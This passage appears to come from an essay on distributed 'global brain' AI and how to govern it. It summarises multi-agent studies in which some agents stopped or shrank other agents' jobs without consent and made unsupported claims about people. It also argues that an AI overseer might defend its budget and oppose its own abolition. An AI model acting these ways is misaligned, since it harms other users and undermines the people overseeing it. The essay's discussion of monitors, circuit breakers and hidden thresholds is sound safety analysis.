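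Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data and so discover that it missed patients. When they did discover this, they were less likely to try to fix it. Across the models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team, but only 4 points higher after the researchers accounted for testing, discovery and attempted repairs. The explanation worked less well for the news task.

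The programmers stayed within their assignments, which is usually what people want from an AI agent, and the team was careless as a result. None of this is power-seeking. Challenge propagation divides work in a similar way. In the clinic example, no member had the job of checking whether the vaccines had spoiled while the refrigerator was warm.

In the study, having agents review one another's work didn't reliably close the gap, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems. Group chats didn't reliably close it either. The best remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead who could change any part of the program.

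These reviewers were copies of the agents they reviewed, and all were Claude models, so a mixed group might notice more. The researchers also treat the single agent's choice as the standard, although a hospital with little money might prefer a different balance between cost and missed cases. Still, the result gives little reason to expect that a global brain could rely on its members to catch one another's mistakes.

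### Agents that work for different people

The team in the sepsis study shared a task, but agents in a global brain would often represent people who want different things. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested such agents in 77 scenarios where users shared a limited resource. In one version, a single coordinator acted for everyone. In the other, each user had their own agent, and the agents could message one another. The table gives some of the results for Claude Opus 5.

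| What the users shared | Measure | Separate agents | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget for research jobs | Share of the best possible value | 30% | 64% |
| A queue for merging software changes before a deadline | Share of the best possible value | 81% | 92% |
| A clinic's full calendar, with each patient's details spread over several calls | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 70% | 85% |

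In a fourth setting, groups placed a shared food order or travel booking. The coordinator followed a particular user's request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

Most of this was poor coordination. As the teams sharing a computing budget grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent. In the group bookings, someone had nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent often hadn't received it before committing. Agents in the bookings also made unsupported claims about people in 58 per cent of Opus 5's episodes and 53 per cent of Sonnet 5's.

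Some behaviour looked more like competition for resources. When agents shared a computing budget, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other agents' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode. Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times on average, and Opus 5 never did. An agent that takes computing power from others to finish its own user's work is behaving as Bostrom would predict.

Yet within the same scenario, groups where this happened usually scored higher than groups where it didn't. Taking resources may have been a crude way to decide which jobs mattered. Another AI model judged whether there had been consent, and Paliskara and colleagues didn't compare its judgments with people's. Even so, the large difference between models suggests that how much members compete depends a lot on how companies train them.

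A network whose agents often stall or act before reading their messages would find it hard to take over anything. This protection may not last, because better instructions could make the network far more capable without changing its members' drives. When the researchers told every clinic agent to avoid alternatives to a same-day visit, act on information from other callers and book before ending the call, success across all the clinic scenarios rose from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent for Opus 5. The coordinator's success rate was 84.3 per cent.

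### Designing a safer network

Most discussions of AGI assume that it will be a single identifiable system. *The gathering swarm*, Gharbawi's article on AI and finance, challenges that assumption. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind call the alternative, a network of agents, "patchwork AGI". For example, one agent might find company filings for a financial report, a second extract the figures, a third analyse them and a fourth put the results together. None could do the whole job. A large enough network of such agents might be able to do everything a person can, without anyone noticing when it reached that point.

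They propose four layers of protection, in the hope that a failure in one won't coincide with failures in the others:

- market rules that reward safe behaviour and limit what agents can do
- minimum standards for each agent, including a reliable way to stop it
- monitoring by people and software
- laws on liability, insurance, monopoly and international cooperation

The agents would trade in a "sandbox", a market with controlled connections to the outside world. Each agent would have an unforgeable identity, listed in a central directory and linked to a legal owner. For agents inside the market, this would answer part of Schneider's worry that nobody can tell where a network begins and ends. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop trading if, say, a group of agents suddenly took over much of the computing power.

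Before an important task, an agent might also have to deposit a bond and lose it if an overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently. If cheating would gain £1,000 and the overseer detects one case in five, the bond has to exceed

£1,000 / 0.2 = £5,000

This could work well against ordinary fraud, but it wouldn't deter a takeover, since an agent that controlled the market would probably control the deposits too.

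Tomašev and colleagues think a network may be easier to govern than a single AGI because regulators can observe and limit transactions between agents, whereas much of what happens inside one large model is obscure. This is perhaps the best safety argument for a distributed intelligence. It applies even to a network that has drives, but only if agents transact where regulators can see them.

Customers may also choose a less careful agent if safety checks make the careful one slower and more expensive. Tomašev and colleagues suggest certificates that would let safe agents charge more, but they admit that the costs and risks of complex tasks are hard to estimate. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), a rival proposal based on the separation of powers, also acknowledges that its measures against monopoly, which limit concentration, don't specifically address safe agents losing business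 to cheaper ones.

Rules against monopoly would deal more directly with the concentration of work. Tomašev and colleagues want to prevent any agent, owner or group from gaining an outsized share of power and computing, and to inspect those that seek power excessively. The limits would have to apply to groups as well as individuals, because otherwise a hundred small agents with one owner could each pass inspection.

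### Whether the centre comes back

A directory, a monitoring service and a switch that can stop trading look like the beginnings of central control, which a global brain was supposed to lack.

Some central rules help members with different goals without giving the network an aim. One example is requiring an agent to read its messages before it can place an order. Paliskara and colleagues tested this rule by rerunning group bookings that had previously failed. Opus 5 honoured the request in 45.5 per cent of new attempts with no changes, and in 73.1 per cent with the rule. Allowing only a lead agent to place the order made almost no difference, at 47.4 per cent.

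Other rules set the group's goal. In the software queue, Opus 5 agents did about as well without a lead as with one, provided they all knew the release manager's order of priority, but they were then carrying out one person's ranking. The teams that shared a computing budget did better when they had a lead with instructions to create the most value. That lead had an objective for the whole group, and Heylighen's network was meant to work without such an objective.

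A circuit breaker falls somewhere between the two. It sets no goal for ordinary trade, but in an emergency someone has to decide which activities are essential and may continue. Tomašev and colleagues would also have overseers enforce monitoring thresholds that are hidden from the agents, because agents that knew the thresholds could stay just below them.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge the conflict between a decentralised market and central oversight. They warn that powerful people, or the patchwork AGI itself, might capture the oversight system and disable it or turn it against others. They call for governors who remain accountable but don't settle how to keep them so.

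Heylighen could accept some of these arrangements, since he allows for legal constraints and for a body that represents all users. But the more such a body can do, the harder it is to claim that nobody controls the network. Its goal would be to keep the network safe for decades, which it could do only if it continued to exist, so Bostrom's argument for self-preservation would apply to it. It would have reason to defend its budget, extend its monitoring and oppose its own abolition, as government agencies sometimes do.

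People can vote out a government or close an agency, but an overseer would be harder to remove if it had to be an AI system. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) argues that people often won't be able to supervise AI agents in real time, because the agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, and recommends setting guardrails in advance. People would have time to debate and revise these guardrails, but agents may find ways around them that nobody anticipated. An AI overseer could respond quickly enough, but it would need a long-term goal and the power to stop every other member of the network, which would bring back many of the dangers of a standalone superintelligence.
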